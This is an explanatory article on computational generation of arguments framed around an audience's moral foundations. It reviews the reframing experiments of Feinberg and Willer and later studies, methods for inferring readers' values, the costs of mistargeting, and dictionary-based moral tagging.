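# Automatically generating persuasive arguments tuned to an audience's moral values

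## What a morally framed argument is

Automatically generating morally framed arguments is a task in computational argumentation, the branch of computer science that studies software for finding, analysing and writing arguments. The system takes a topic, a side and a set of moral values, and returns an argument for that side that appeals to those values. If the topic is school uniforms, the side is in favour and the value is fairness, the argument should be about equal treatment and not mention respect for teachers. Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Debater*, built such a system on Project Debater, IBM's software for debating people.

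The idea comes from social psychology. In political arguments, people tend to appeal to their own values, even when their listener holds different ones. Feinberg and Willer (2019), in *Moral reframing*, report that fewer than one in ten participants in their earlier experiments wrote an appeal that drew on the other side's values, even when offered a cash prize for persuading that side. A machine that wrote such appeals on request would produce arguments that people seldom write unprompted.

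### Moral foundations theory

The values usually come from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out in 2004. They compared lists of virtues from many cultures and eras with evolutionary accounts of social behaviour, and looked for concerns that turned up in both. The theory settled on five, which it calls foundations. Zangari, Greco and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models*, summarise each by the problem it evolved to solve and the emotions and virtues that go with it:

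| Foundation | Problem | Emotions | Virtues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting children | Compassion for a victim, anger at the perpetrator | Kindness |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Anger, gratitude, guilt | Justice, trustworthiness |
| Loyalty | Holding a group together | Group pride, rage at traitors | Patriotism, self-sacrifice |
| Authority | Getting on within a hierarchy | Respect, fear | Obedience, deference |
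| Purity (or sanctity) | Avoiding disease | Disgust | Temperance, chastity, piety, cleanliness |

Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, call care and fairness the individualizing foundations because both treat morality as protecting individuals. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, which concern groups and the roles and duties that hold people in them. In this account, a foundation is a psychological system, not a value or virtue itself. It is innate in outline and then shaped by experience, and it makes some moral arguments more appealing to a person than others. Zangari and colleagues mention liberty, the resentment of domination, as a proposed additional foundation.

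The theory is best known for finding that in politics, especially American politics, liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives spread their concern more evenly over all five foundations. Graham and colleagues first asked 1,613 adults how relevant 15 considerations were to their judgments of right and wrong, such as whether someone was denied his or her rights. Conservatives rated care and fairness as less relevant than liberals did, and the three binding foundations as more relevant. A second study, of 2,212 people in the United States, added moral statements to agree or disagree with, and the pattern was stronger there. With age, gender, education and income held constant, the standardized coefficients for political identity ranged in absolute size from .32 for care to .67 for loyalty, where 0 would mean no relationship. But the differences were "neither binary nor absolute".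 People across the spectrum rated care and fairness as very relevant, and liberals did not, on average, dismiss the binding foundations.

Later work disputes the size of the gap between liberals and conservatives. Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021), in *Moral foundations and political orientation*, found that data from the field's most popular survey website appear to inflate it. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2025), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, found that the two groups judge concrete wrongs in much the same way. Argument generation needs readers to differ in the values they rank highest, and it needs the five foundations to describe those values well enough to guide the writing, but it does not need those differences to follow political lines.

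### How a value enters an argument

A common type of argument supports or opposes an action because of its consequences. *Automatic Generation of Structured Explanations for Arguments from Consequences* (Kobbe, 2023) divides this type into three parts. The effect premise is that the action will have some consequence, the judgment premise is that the consequence is good or bad, and the conclusion is that one should or should not take the action. Someone who says that investing in renewable energy reduces CO2 emissions states only the effect premise, leaving the listener to infer that the reduction is good and that one should invest.

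Moral foundations belong to the judgment premise because they explain why a person would consider the consequence good or bad. Two arguments on the same side can differ in this premise. Kobbe gives two arguments against legal prostitution, one describing it as gender-based violence (care) and the other as a source of sexually transmitted disease (purity).

A morally framed argument supports its conclusion by appealing to one or more chosen moral foundations. A simple test of whether an argument appeals to a foundation is to imagine a reader who gives that foundation no weight. If the argument is just as strong for that reader, it does not appeal to it, even if it mentions the foundation.

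The position that schools should require uniforms illustrates the difference a moral foundation makes to an argument. By definition, every pupil wears the same outfit under such a rule.

| Foundation | Argument |
|---|---|
| Care | Schools should require uniforms. When every pupil wears the same outfit, bullies have one weapon fewer against a child whose family has little money, and a school's first duty is to protect that child. |
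| Fairness | Schools should require uniforms. When every pupil wears the same outfit, the rule asks the same of rich and poor, and nobody can buy a higher standing in the classroom. |
| Loyalty | Schools should require uniforms. When every pupil wears the same outfit, they all carry the school's colours, and they learn to stand by one another. |
| Authority | Schools should require uniforms. When every pupil wears the same outfit, they all show respect for their teachers and for the customs of the school, as children should. |
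| Purity | Schools should require uniforms. When every pupil wears the same outfit, vanity and display stay outside the gate, and the school remains a clean and modest place, set apart for learning. |

Changing the values an argument appeals to can also change its factual claims, because a framing often needs a further premise of its own about effects. The care version assumes that children bully one another over clothes, and the loyalty version assumes that shared colours create attachment. Neither assumption follows from the fact the two versions share.

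Each of the five should be compared with a generic (or uncontrolled) argument, which the same system produces for the same topic and side without any instruction about moral values. A generic argument for uniforms might be that they save families a decision every morning. It could also be about bullying, since the system can raise moral concerns without being told to. Some topics also tend to evoke particular foundations even without an instruction. Alshomary and colleagues cite respect and obedience as typical concerns when people discuss uniforms in terms of authority, but in the online texts on uniforms that they labelled automatically, authority made up only 8% of the moral labels and loyalty 38%.

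### Moral reframing and its neighbours

Moral framing is a property of a text, while moral reframing also depends on the audience. It means arguing for a position by appealing to values the audience holds, when the position is usually defended with other values. In the standard example from Feinberg and Willer, an advocate of same-sex marriage tells conservatives that gay Americans are proud and patriotic, rather than that they deserve equal rights. The authority argument for uniforms is morally framed, but it is not moral reframing when the reader is a parent who already favours strict schools. The fairness argument is moral reframing for a parent who dislikes uniforms as regimentation and ranks fairness above everything else. Moral matching is the degree to which an argument appeals to the values its reader ranks highest, and the field's working assumption is that more matching makes an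 argument more persuasive.

Researchers now prompt language models to use this technique. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt that tells one model to change another's opinion by working out its core values from the conversation and presenting the opposing view as consistent with them. A separate prompt restricts the model to facts, data and research. Comparing the two helps distinguish persuading someone that a consequence will happen from persuading them that it matters.

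An argument can use moral language without being morally framed in the sense used here. "It is your duty to support uniforms" is a plain moral appeal, which urges the reader to act without giving a reason based on any moral foundation. The boundary is blurry, because the word "duties" appears in one of the survey items that Graham and colleagues use to measure authority. Software that looks for such words may well classify the sentence as an authority appeal. Published experiments blur the boundary too. Kodapanakkal et al., in *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitude*, mention the patriotic case for same-sex marriage together with messages that called recycling "harmful and immoral". "Harmful" already suggests the care foundation, whereas "immoral" states a judgment without a reason.

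Emotional language is easier to separate from moral framing in principle, since either can occur without the other. "Uniforms are hideous" expresses strong feeling but appeals to no foundation, while the fairness argument for uniforms is morally framed but rather dry. In practice, the two often occur together. Each foundation has its characteristic emotions, which may account for part of an argument's persuasive effect. When Feinberg and Willer tested a purity argument for protecting the environment, the disgust that conservatives reported after reading it statistically accounted for some of its effect.

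Personalization by age or party selects an argument based on the reader's group. A system could show retired people whichever message had worked on other retired people without representing any values. Party can stand in for values when nothing better is available, as when Alshomary and colleagues recruited liberals and conservatives as their two audiences. The risk is that a message in conservative language may persuade conservatives because they think its author is one of them. Feinberg and Willer describe an experiment on environmental appeals in which this was largely what happened.

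Reframing also keeps the position the same. An advocate who reframes the case for school uniforms still wants every pupil to wear one, but offers a different reason. Proposing optional uniforms in response to resistance would be a compromise, because it changes the conclusion.

### Hard cases

A sentence can mention a moral foundation without appealing to it. "Obedience to a head teacher is a poor reason to dress children alike" is full of authority words, so a program that counted words would label it authority, but the argument is no weaker for a reader who cares nothing for authority. Similarly, in the training set of Alshomary and colleagues, "Gun laws are only obeyed by law abiding people" is labeled authority, although its point is presumably that such laws fail to stop criminals.

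An argument can invoke the negative side of a moral foundation without rejecting the foundation. An argument that uniforms humiliate children who hate how they look is a care argument, because it works only on readers who mind the humiliation. Kobbe treats each virtue and its opposing vice as a single category, partly because the vocabulary of harm can express care, as in the sentence "I could never hurt you".

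A purely factual sentence can carry an unstated moral appeal. One of Kobbe's examples, from a debate on gay marriage, merely reports how people have traditionally defined marriage. It becomes an argument against gay marriage only with the added premise that tradition deserves respect, which appeals to the authority foundation. Classifying a sentence therefore requires considering its conclusion too. Sometimes the foundation is still ambiguous. "Pupils here have worn this blazer since 1920" can support keeping the blazer through either respect for custom or attachment to the school. Readers can supply whichever premise comes more naturally to them, so a writer who needs a particular foundation should name it.

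An argument can appeal to two foundations at once. "A uniform stops rich pupils from humiliating poor ones" appeals to both care and fairness, and the definition allows this. Problems arise when someone asks for fairness alone and gets an argument like this one, or asks for both and gets a text entirely about care. Whether these count as failures depends on how one states the task.

### The task as a function

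Let *M* be the set {care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity}. A generator is a function *G* that takes a topic *t*, a stance *s* (for or against) and a non-empty set of foundations *F* drawn from *M*, and returns an argument *a*:

*G*(*t*, *s*, *F*) = *a*

With five foundations, there are 31 possible choices of *F* for each topic and stance. One example in Alshomary and colleagues combines the topic of globalization, the stance in favour, and the set {loyalty, authority, purity}.

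The set of foundations that *a* appeals to is *μ*(*a*). The output is correct if *a* addresses *t*, takes side *s*, and *μ*(*a*) is a non-empty subset of *F*. Alshomary and colleagues apply this condition to each sentence, discarding any that has no moral label or has one outside the request. Their rule would discard the line about rich and poor pupils if the user requested only fairness. A text entirely about care satisfies a request for both care and fairness. A stricter condition, *μ*(*a*) = *F*, would reject that text, and is better when a user wants every chosen value to appear.

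This formula does not include the reader. To tune an argument to a particular reader *r*, a system needs a second function *V* that maps *r* to the foundations that reader ranks highest. It then computes *G*(*t*, *s*, *V*(*r*)). Either function can fail separately. If *V* returns the wrong foundations, an excellent generator will still write a good argument, but one suited to someone with different values. The formula also does not require truth, so an argument can satisfy every condition on *μ*(*a*) and still be false.

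The five labels are also coarse. A request for a fairness argument could produce an appeal to equal shares or to rewards in proportion to merit, and these attract different people. In a charity experiment that Feinberg and Willer describe, liberals were more likely to donate after an appeal to equality, while an appeal to proportionality worked better on conservatives.

*M* could instead hold values from the main alternative to moral foundations theory, the theory of basic values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. Schwartz surveyed a wide variety of values and reduced them statistically to ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They form a circle in which neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict. The scheme is broader than moral foundations theory because it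 includes motives, such as achievement and pleasure, that few people would call moral. It also covers the most obvious objection to school uniforms, that pupils should choose their own clothes, which Schwartz would class as self-direction. This objection does not fit naturally under any of the five moral foundations, which is one argument for adding liberty to them.

The case for building a generator of morally framed arguments rests on five claims, each of which poses a question:

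1. Does matching an audience's values persuade, and can anyone know those values well enough to match them?
2. Can a machine recognise a moral appeal in text?
3. Can a machine produce an argument that appeals to the foundations someone has chosen?
4. Does the result persuade better than a generic argument for the same topic and side?
5. Does the argument stay accurate when its values change?

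## Whether matching an audience's values persuades, and how those values are known

The first of the five claims is that matching an audience's values persuades, and that someone can find out what those values are. Psychologists tested whether matching persuades with messages that people wrote, years before language models could write such messages.

### The founding experiments

Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, suspected that American conservatives cared less about the environment than liberals did because arguments for protecting it nearly always appealed to care. They had coders rate how much each of 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces drew on the five moral foundations, on a scale from 0 to 6. Care scored highest in both groups. In the videos it averaged 3.66, while purity scored lowest at 2.21.

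The researchers then wrote the missing argument, a case for protecting the environment based on purity, and tested it on 308 people. Each person read one of three texts: a care message about the destruction of nature and the need to protect it, a purity message about how contaminated the environment had become and the need to clean it, or a history of neckties. Conservatives who read the purity message scored 0.60 scale points higher on environmental attitudes than those who read the care message, and 0.39 points higher than those who read about neckties. Their belief in global warming was higher by similar amounts. Liberals' environmental attitudes were much the same after all three texts, and after the purity message the gap in attitudes between liberals and conservatives was too small to detect.

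There are two reasons for caution. The messages differed in their photographs as well as their values, with tree stumps for care and a person drinking dirty water for purity. The "conservatives" were also only slightly conservative. The sample leaned left, and the figures are a statistical model's estimates for someone one standard deviation to the right of the sample's average, which is about 4.4 on a scale where 4 is the midpoint and 7 is extremely conservative.

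Feinberg and Willer (2015), in *From Gulf to Bridge*, extended the test to four more policies and to liberal readers. They wrote short opinion articles using words from a published list of moral vocabulary, and checked with pilot readers that each article expressed the intended foundation. Readers then rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 5.

| Position | Matched appeal | Comparison text | Participants | Target readers | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
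|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | Purity: uninsured people mean more disease | Fairness: health care is a right | 258 | Conservatives | 0.38 (0.03 to 0.72) |
| High military spending | Fairness: the forces help poor recruits rise | Loyalty and authority: the forces unite a great nation | 306 | Liberals | 0.52 (0.18 to 0.86) |
| Same-sex marriage | Loyalty: gay couples are patriotic Americans | Fairness: citizens deserve equal treatment | 261 | Conservatives | 0.58 (0.18 to 0.98) |
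| Same-sex marriage | Loyalty, as above | A history of skiing | 261 | Conservatives | 0.52 (0.02 to 1.02) |
| English as the official language | Fairness: immigrants would face less discrimination | A history of neckties | 278 | Liberals | 0.42 (0.07 to 0.77) |

These differences would be roughly 10 to 15 points on a 0 to 100 scale. That is a lot for an article of about 300 words, but the intervals are wide, and several nearly reach zero. A second health care measure, support for universal coverage in general, rose by only 0.26, which could have been chance.

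Most of these comparisons set a matched appeal against a mismatched one, so a difference could arise because the mismatched appeal put readers off. The same-sex marriage experiment tested for this with a control article on the history of skiing. Conservatives who read the fairness article were no more opposed to same-sex marriage than those who read the control, so the loyalty article had moved people toward the policy. Because the control made no argument, this result does not show whether the loyalty article would have been more persuasive than a generic argument. Liberals supported same-sex marriage more after the fairness article than after the loyalty one, by 0.44 points, so a campaign that sends the same reframed message to everybody may lose a little support among people who already agree with it.

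Voelkel and Willer (2019), in *Resolving the Progressive Paradox*, came closer to the right comparison, with a much larger sample. Their 2,443 participants read about Scott Miller, a fictional Democrat running for president on a higher minimum wage, public works, health coverage and parental leave. He justified this platform by economic justice and compassion in one version, and by patriotism, family and respect for tradition in another. A control version gave the same platform with no moral case for it, which is close to a generic argument but not quite one.

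Conservatives supported Miller 13 percentage points more in the patriotic version than in either the justice version or the control. Moderates also preferred the patriotic version, by 5 points over the justice version and 6 over the control, which Voelkel and Willer had not expected. Liberals showed no significant difference. "Conservative" meant 6 on the 7-point scale, so this result, unlike the earlier ones, does not depend on near-moderates. A second experiment, on a nationally representative sample of 1,695 people, supported the same conclusion. The researchers had preregistered it, filing their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

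These effects apply to people who understood the message. In the national sample, Voelkel and Willer excluded 322 people who failed comprehension checks, about one in six of those who had otherwise completed the survey. A real audience would include such people. The patriotic speech also combined praise for loyalty and tradition with praise for hard work and the "freedom to forge your own path", which is closer to liberty than to any of the five foundations. The experiment therefore shows that a combination of conservative values persuades conservatives, but not which value was responsible.

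### Why a matched message might work

The usual explanation is that readers notice a fit between the argument and their own values. Two results from Feinberg and Willer's 2015 experiments support this. Liberals who read the fairness case for military spending came to see the armed forces as reducing inequality, which statistically accounted for part of their increase in support. The argument's novelty did not explain the effect once the analysis included this change. In the experiment on official English, the researchers measured how strongly each reader endorsed fairness instead of assuming it from politics. The fairness article raised support by 0.48 points among readers who endorsed fairness strongly and had no significant effect on those who did not.

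Another explanation is that readers take the author for one of their own. Feinberg and Willer raised this possibility about their own purity message in 2013, and *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values Depends on the Target Group* cites evidence that both processes may contribute. Miller's party label is weak evidence against this explanation, because readers could see from it that he was not a Republican. But the patriotic version worked largely by making conservatives feel that he shared their values, which is a judgment about the speaker as much as about the argument. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because people who come to like a candidate may then decide that he thinks like them.

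If an argument persuades because it fits the audience's values, generated text should work without a named author. But if readers respond to who seems to have written it, the same text may no longer persuade them once they learn that a machine wrote it.

### Null and mixed results

Other researchers have looked for the effect and not found it. *Green and Good*, a preregistered experiment with 715 US adults, tested climate messages framed by each of the five moral foundations. It measured participants' endorsement of the foundations directly instead of inferring it from their politics. Matched messages did not increase support for climate policy, and readers did not rate them as more effective, but they did rate mismatched messages lower. These results suggest that a system that tailors arguments to moral values would risk lower ratings when it misjudges its audience, with no benefit when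 it judges correctly.

*Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours* reports an experiment on attitudes and behaviour toward refugees. Care and fairness messages made participants more willing to vote for a pro-refugee candidate, but did not change the other two measures of attitude, concern over refugee numbers and views on refugee policy. No frame changed what participants did for refugees.

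Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024), in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, consider the evidence positive overall but name five papers in which reframing failed or only partly worked. Findings conflict even within a single topic. They report that videos by Kaplan and colleagues (2023) weakened conservatives' beliefs against face masks for at least a week, and cite Luttrell and Trentadue (2024) as evidence to the contrary. They also relay Feinberg and Willer's defence that the failed messages may have been badly written, and so stirred the wrong emotions or did not sound right to readers. This may well be true, but any failure could be explained this way afterwards. Researchers could test the explanation by having readers judge the messages first, then using those judgments to predict which messages will persuade.

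The most useful of the later studies casts doubt on what counts as a match. Moral foundations theory holds that conservatives care about all five foundations to a similar degree. If so, a care argument should match their values as well as a purity argument does, and only liberals should be hard to reach with some of the foundations. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, tested this with 375 people and nine issues. Participants gave their opinions before and after reading short arguments, while a control group read none. Each issue had an individualizing argument and a binding argument of about the same length. For example, the individualizing argument for banning pornography was that the industry exploits women, and the binding argument was that it is indecent and sinful.

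The results supported the asymmetry. Individualizing arguments moved both liberals and conservatives, while binding arguments moved conservatives. Jansson and Strimling also cite an analysis of 74 moral issues over 44 years, in which the balance of individualizing arguments for and against a position explained more than half of the variation in how fast public opinion changed, while binding arguments explained little.

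This conflicts with the 2013 experiment, where the care message did not change conservatives' views. Familiarity may be part of the reason. Care was already the standard argument for protecting the environment, and conservatives who had heard it many times without being convinced had little reason to be convinced by hearing it again, whereas a purity argument was new to them. If so, the best value for a message depends on what its readers have already heard about the topic as well as on their morals, and a system would need information about both.

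Moral reframing is one kind of framing. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on political framing of all kinds. Framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes, but only small effects in the more realistic studies, where people also met a rival frame. Effects on behaviour were negligible. Nearly all the experiments above showed people only one side. Outside the laboratory, a parent deciding about school uniforms will probably hear the other side too, so the effect is more likely to be small.

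### Inferring values from party

A generator needs information about a reader's values to match them, and *V* provides it in the formula *G*(*t*, *s*, *V*(*r*)). The simplest version of *V* uses the reader's politics, assigning care and fairness to liberals and loyalty, authority and purity to conservatives. Most of the founding experiments used this method.

The official English experiment shows that political ideology is a rough guide to a person's moral values. Its 278 participants filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the standard survey of how much a person relies on each foundation. Feinberg and Willer subtracted each person's average score on the other four foundations from their fairness score. The result correlated with political ideology at −.53, where −1 would be a perfect negative relationship and 0 none, so more conservative participants tended to favour fairness less.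 Participants also ranked the five foundations directly, and the correlation with ideology was then only −.24. Squaring −.24 shows that the two share about 6% of their variation. Matching depends on what a reader ranks highest, which political ideology predicts only weakly.

The lookup also treats a group's distinctive values as its highest ones. Conservatives care more about purity than liberals do, but they may still care more about other values. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) asked people for their top moral value, and most liberals and most conservatives named care. A system that sent every conservative a purity argument would therefore miss the top value of most of them.

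### Asking with a questionnaire

Another way to learn an audience's values is to ask them directly, using the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 items and takes a few minutes. Feinberg and Willer used one of the items to catch inattentive participants, excluding anyone who said that being good at maths was relevant to whether a person is moral.

Its scores are somewhat noisy. Researchers check a scale's reliability with a measure called alpha, which shows how well the scale's items agree with one another, with 1 being perfect agreement. In that sample, alpha ranged from .66 for fairness to .86 for purity. This is good enough for comparing groups, but choosing one person's top foundation means comparing five noisy scores, and when two are close, the order can easily be wrong. A system could treat near-ties as ties and appeal to both foundations.

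People's measured moral values predict how far arguments persuade them in some experiments, including on official English, but not in *Green and Good*. Jansson and Strimling also report that people's support for a group of moral foundations predicted how far arguments from that group moved them, in line with their hypothesis that it would do so even among people with the same politics. Questionnaires are hard for a campaign to use because the people it most wants to persuade have little reason to fill them in.

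### Listening in conversation

A person can also learn someone's values by talking to them. *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla, Levine and Broockman, 2022) reports a preregistered field experiment on this with Planned Parenthood of Northern New England, which campaigns for abortion rights. In the experiment, 52 canvassers talked with 1,034 voters, listened for the moral values each voter expressed, and then made their case in terms of those values.

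The conversations greatly increased voters' interest in taking action, and there was some evidence that they changed views on policy. An earlier study of long canvassing conversations about abortion found no effect on attitudes, which suggests that the tailoring helped, but other differences between the two campaigns could also explain the contrast. The increased interest may not have led to action, since the framing meta-analysis found that framing rarely changes behaviour.

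This experiment is the closest human equivalent of what a conversational system would do. The canvassers did not need to know anything about a voter in advance, and the voter could correct a wrong guess before the canvasser built an argument on it. Instruction probably matters, because people seldom reframe arguments unprompted. They find it easier to recognise a reframed argument. When Feinberg and Willer showed people two ready-made arguments for their own side and asked which would better persuade opponents, 64% of liberals and 85% of conservatives picked the reframed one.

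### Reading what a person writes

Many of the people a system might address have already written about the topic. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, studied whether values inferred from such writing predict persuasion. They used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters record a change of view by awarding the commenter a "delta".

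They used 19 values from a refined version of Schwartz's theory. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each comment together with the conversation before it and rated every value:

- X if the comment does not express the value
- 0 if the comment opposes it
- 1 if the comment endorses it weakly
- 2 if the comment endorses it strongly

Each person's ratings form a value vector, a list of 19 entries that the program updates during the conversation. An X leaves an entry unchanged, a 0 replaces whatever was there, and an endorsement stands until the person explicitly opposes that value. For the analysis, the researchers coded both weak and strong endorsement as 1.

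Misalignment is the average gap between the poster's vector *p* and the commenter's vector *c*, taken over the set *K* of values that both have expressed:

misalignment = (1/|*K*|) × Σ |*p*ₖ − *c*ₖ|, summed over each value *k* in *K*

Since every entry in *K* is now 0 or 1, misalignment is the share of jointly expressed values on which the two people disagree. Suppose a poster attacks school uniforms by endorsing self-direction and opposing conformity. The commenter endorses self-direction, conformity and security. They agree on self-direction and disagree on conformity, so misalignment is 1/2. Security does not count because the poster did not express it. If the commenter then complains that fashion forces pupils to conform, and the model rates this as opposing conformity, misalignment falls to 0.

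Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh took 135 posts, each with at least one conversation that earned a delta and one that did not, and measured misalignment twice. Initial misalignment compares the post with the commenter's first reply. Cumulative misalignment uses the vectors at the end of the conversation. They then estimated how each predicts a delta:

| Measure | Coefficient | Standard error | *p* | Change in the odds of a delta per standard deviation |
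|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial misalignment | −0.10 | 0.10 | .30 | About 10% lower, not significant |
| Cumulative misalignment | −0.38 | 0.11 | < .001 | About 32% lower |

The researchers read this as a sign of value reframing, meaning that successful commenters come to emphasise values the poster has expressed, rather than being aligned with the poster from the start.

This is hard to conclude because the conversations differed in length. Those that earned a delta averaged 3.78 comments, against 2.58 for the rest, and both participants expressed more values in them. A longer exchange gives a commenter more chances to persuade by any means, including plain facts. It also gives both vectors more chances to change, and perhaps to converge. Length could therefore produce the association even if values played no part in persuasion. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh chose not to control for length because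 alignment may need time to develop, in which case the control would remove part of a real effect. That is a fair reason, but both explanations remain possible. Comparing conversations after the same number of comments would help separate them.

Agreement about values may also be a result of persuasion rather than a cause of it. The poster's final vector includes what they wrote while changing their mind, and someone who has just accepted an argument is likely to repeat its values.

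Another part of the study avoids most of these problems. For 704 commenters, the researchers averaged the values each had expressed under other posts and compared this average with the new poster's opening statement. Neither measure depends on how the conversation went. Commenters whose usual values were closer to the poster's earned deltas more often, but only slightly, with about 8% lower odds for each standard deviation of distance (a coefficient of −0.08). Successful commenters did not depart further from their usual values than unsuccessful ones did. This suggests that some of the apparent skill in matching values comes from who happens to reply to whom.

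*Understanding Morality behind Human opinion and reasoning* (Kumar and Xiao, 2022) had found a similar pattern on the same forum using a lexicon of moral words. Comments that earned a delta were closer in moral content to the original post than comments that did not. Word counts are weaker evidence for matching, though, because a commenter who quotes the poster or answers point by point will reuse the poster's words whatever values the reply appeals to.

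Neither study checked the inferred values against the writers' own accounts of their values. A post about school uniforms shows which values its author thinks are relevant to uniforms. Those may be the right values to address in a reply, but they may not be the ones the author ranks highest in general.

### The cost of a wrong guess

Every method of learning people's values makes mistakes, so a system's designer needs to know how much harm a mistake does. In the most direct test of this, Reinero and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,455 people, comparing climate messages tailored to each person's actual top value with messages tailored to a presumed one. Two of the experiments were preregistered and used samples matched to the census and balanced politically.

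Messages that matched a person's top value modestly improved outcomes such as concern about climate change and support for climate policy across the political spectrum. Messages based on a wrong assumption about that value backfired among moderates and conservatives. Advocates of climate policy most want to persuade these two groups, and the standard advice has been to appeal to purity when addressing them.

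This is hard to reconcile with the founding experiment, in which a purity message about the environment worked well with conservatives. The two studies used different messages and participants, and people argued about the climate for thirteen years between them. Reinero and colleagues deserve more weight on which message to send to whom, because they measured people's values, which the earlier experiment presumed, and had more than ten times as many participants. *Green and Good*, which found a penalty for mismatched messages, supports their result. Both studies concern climate change, however, and nobody has shown that misjudging an audience's values does the same damage on a less divisive topic, such as school uniforms.

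An experiment on charity appeals shows that the penalty can depend on how one measures it. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) had people and a language model write short posts asking for donations to cancer charities. Some posts were generic, and others were tailored to a demographic profile, such as young, female, left-leaning and religious. Some of the tailored posts were shown to readers who didn't fit the profile. Readers saw six posts and could divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. The posts were tailored to age, sex, politics and religiosity rather than moral values, so the experiment is only an analogy for moral matching.

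In the first experiment, with 658 participants, falsely personalized posts raised less money than the others, while accurately personalized posts did no better than generic ones. In the second, with 642 participants, accurately personalized posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, against 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely personalized ones. A wrong profile therefore barely affected donations in the second experiment, but it did lower readers' opinions of the posts, mainly when the language model had written them. On a 7-point scale of persuasiveness, readers gave the model's generic posts 4.94 and its falsely personalized posts 4.55. For posts by human writers, the ratings hardly differed. Perhaps the model relied more on the profile than the human writers did, which would make a mistake more obvious, but the experiments did not test this.

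### When tailoring pays

These results suggest a simple rule for deciding whether to tailor at all. Let *g* be the gain over a generic argument when the system guesses a reader's top value correctly, and *l* the loss when it guesses wrong. If the chance of a correct guess is *p*, the average benefit of tailoring is

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*

This is positive only when

*p* > *l*/(*g* + *l*)

The numbers in the following table are illustrative and do not come from any experiment.

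| Gain from a correct guess | Loss from a wrong guess | Tailoring pays if the guess is right more than |
|---|---|---|
| 3 pp | 1 pp | 25% of the time |
| 2 pp | 2 pp | 50% of the time |
| 2 pp | 3 pp | 60% of the time |
| 1 pp | 3 pp | 75% of the time |

A random choice among the five foundations is right 20% of the time, which is too rarely to beat a generic argument in any row. For the third row, suppose, again for illustration, that 55% of parents at a school rank care highest and 10% rank authority highest. Sending everyone the authority argument for uniforms would do 2.5 percentage points worse on average than sending a generic one. Sending everyone the care argument would do 0.25 points worse, even though it suits most of them. Choosing each parent's argument with a questionnaire that identified the top value 80% of the time would do 1 point better than the generic argument.

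The system can tailor the argument for readers whose values it predicts with more than 60% confidence and send the rest a generic one. Well-calibrated confidence is therefore as valuable as accuracy, because an overconfident guess sends a reader the wrong argument. The threshold can also differ between readers. Reinero and colleagues reported backfire among moderates and conservatives but not among liberals, so a designer could reasonably require more confidence before tailoring a climate message to a conservative.

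In the second donation experiment, how accurate the guess about a reader's values must be depends heavily on the measure of success. Correct personalization raised donations by 2.6 pp of the bonus and false personalization lowered them by 0.1 pp, so tailoring would be worthwhile if the guess were right just 4% of the time. Readers' ratings of how persuasive the model's posts were did not rise with correct personalization (4.93 against 4.94) and fell by 0.39 points with false personalization, so no level of accuracy would make tailoring worthwhile by that measure. Both calculations treat small, uncertain differences as exact and leave out side effects, such as the tendency of moral frames to harden attitudes.

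Tailoring an argument may help least when the audience's values are easiest to guess. Care is the safest guess for an unknown reader, but many generic arguments already appeal to it. For example, a generic argument for school uniforms may well mention bullying, in which case instructing the system to appeal to care changes little. Tailoring has more potential with parents who rank loyalty or authority highest, but there are fewer of them, and the system needs good evidence to identify them.

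## Detecting which moral values a sentence appeals to

A system that argues from chosen values needs to identify which values a sentence appeals to. In moral tagging, a program classifies whether a sentence appeals to each of the five foundations, so a sentence can receive several labels or none. In the notation introduced earlier, a tagger estimates *μ*(*a*), the set of foundations that an argument *a* appeals to. The Moral Debater uses its tags to choose sentences, and an evaluator can use tags to check which foundations a generated argument appeals to.

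Researchers score a tagger on each foundation separately. Precision *P* is the share of its labels that are right, and recall *R* is the share of true labels that it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

Suppose 10 of 100 sentences about school uniforms appeal to fairness. If a tagger labels 20 sentences as fairness and 8 of those labels are right, its precision is 0.40, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.53. Macro F1 is the average F1 across the five foundations. The baseline for these scores is random guessing, which scores above zero. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that a program that assigns a label at random, as often as the label really occurs, gets an F1 equal to the label's frequency, which is 0.10 for fairness in this example.

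### Counting words

The oldest taggers count words. Graham and colleagues published the Moral Foundations Dictionary in 2009, which lists about 32 virtue entries and 32 vice entries for each foundation. Some entries are stems, so "compassion*" also matches "compassionate". The tagger counts the matches for each foundation and divides by the length of the text. In "Uniforms protect poorer pupils from cruel remarks", two of the seven words ("protect" and "cruel") are care words, so the care score is 0.29.

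*Exploring Morality in Argumentation* (Kobbe, Rehbein and colleagues, 2020) describes the errors that arise when moral values are detected by counting words from a list. The stem "defen*" matches "defenestration" and counts it as a care word, while "church*" matches "Churchill" and counts it as a purity word. "Fair" counts towards fairness even when it means a carnival. The method also ignores negation and misses any moral word that is not on the list.

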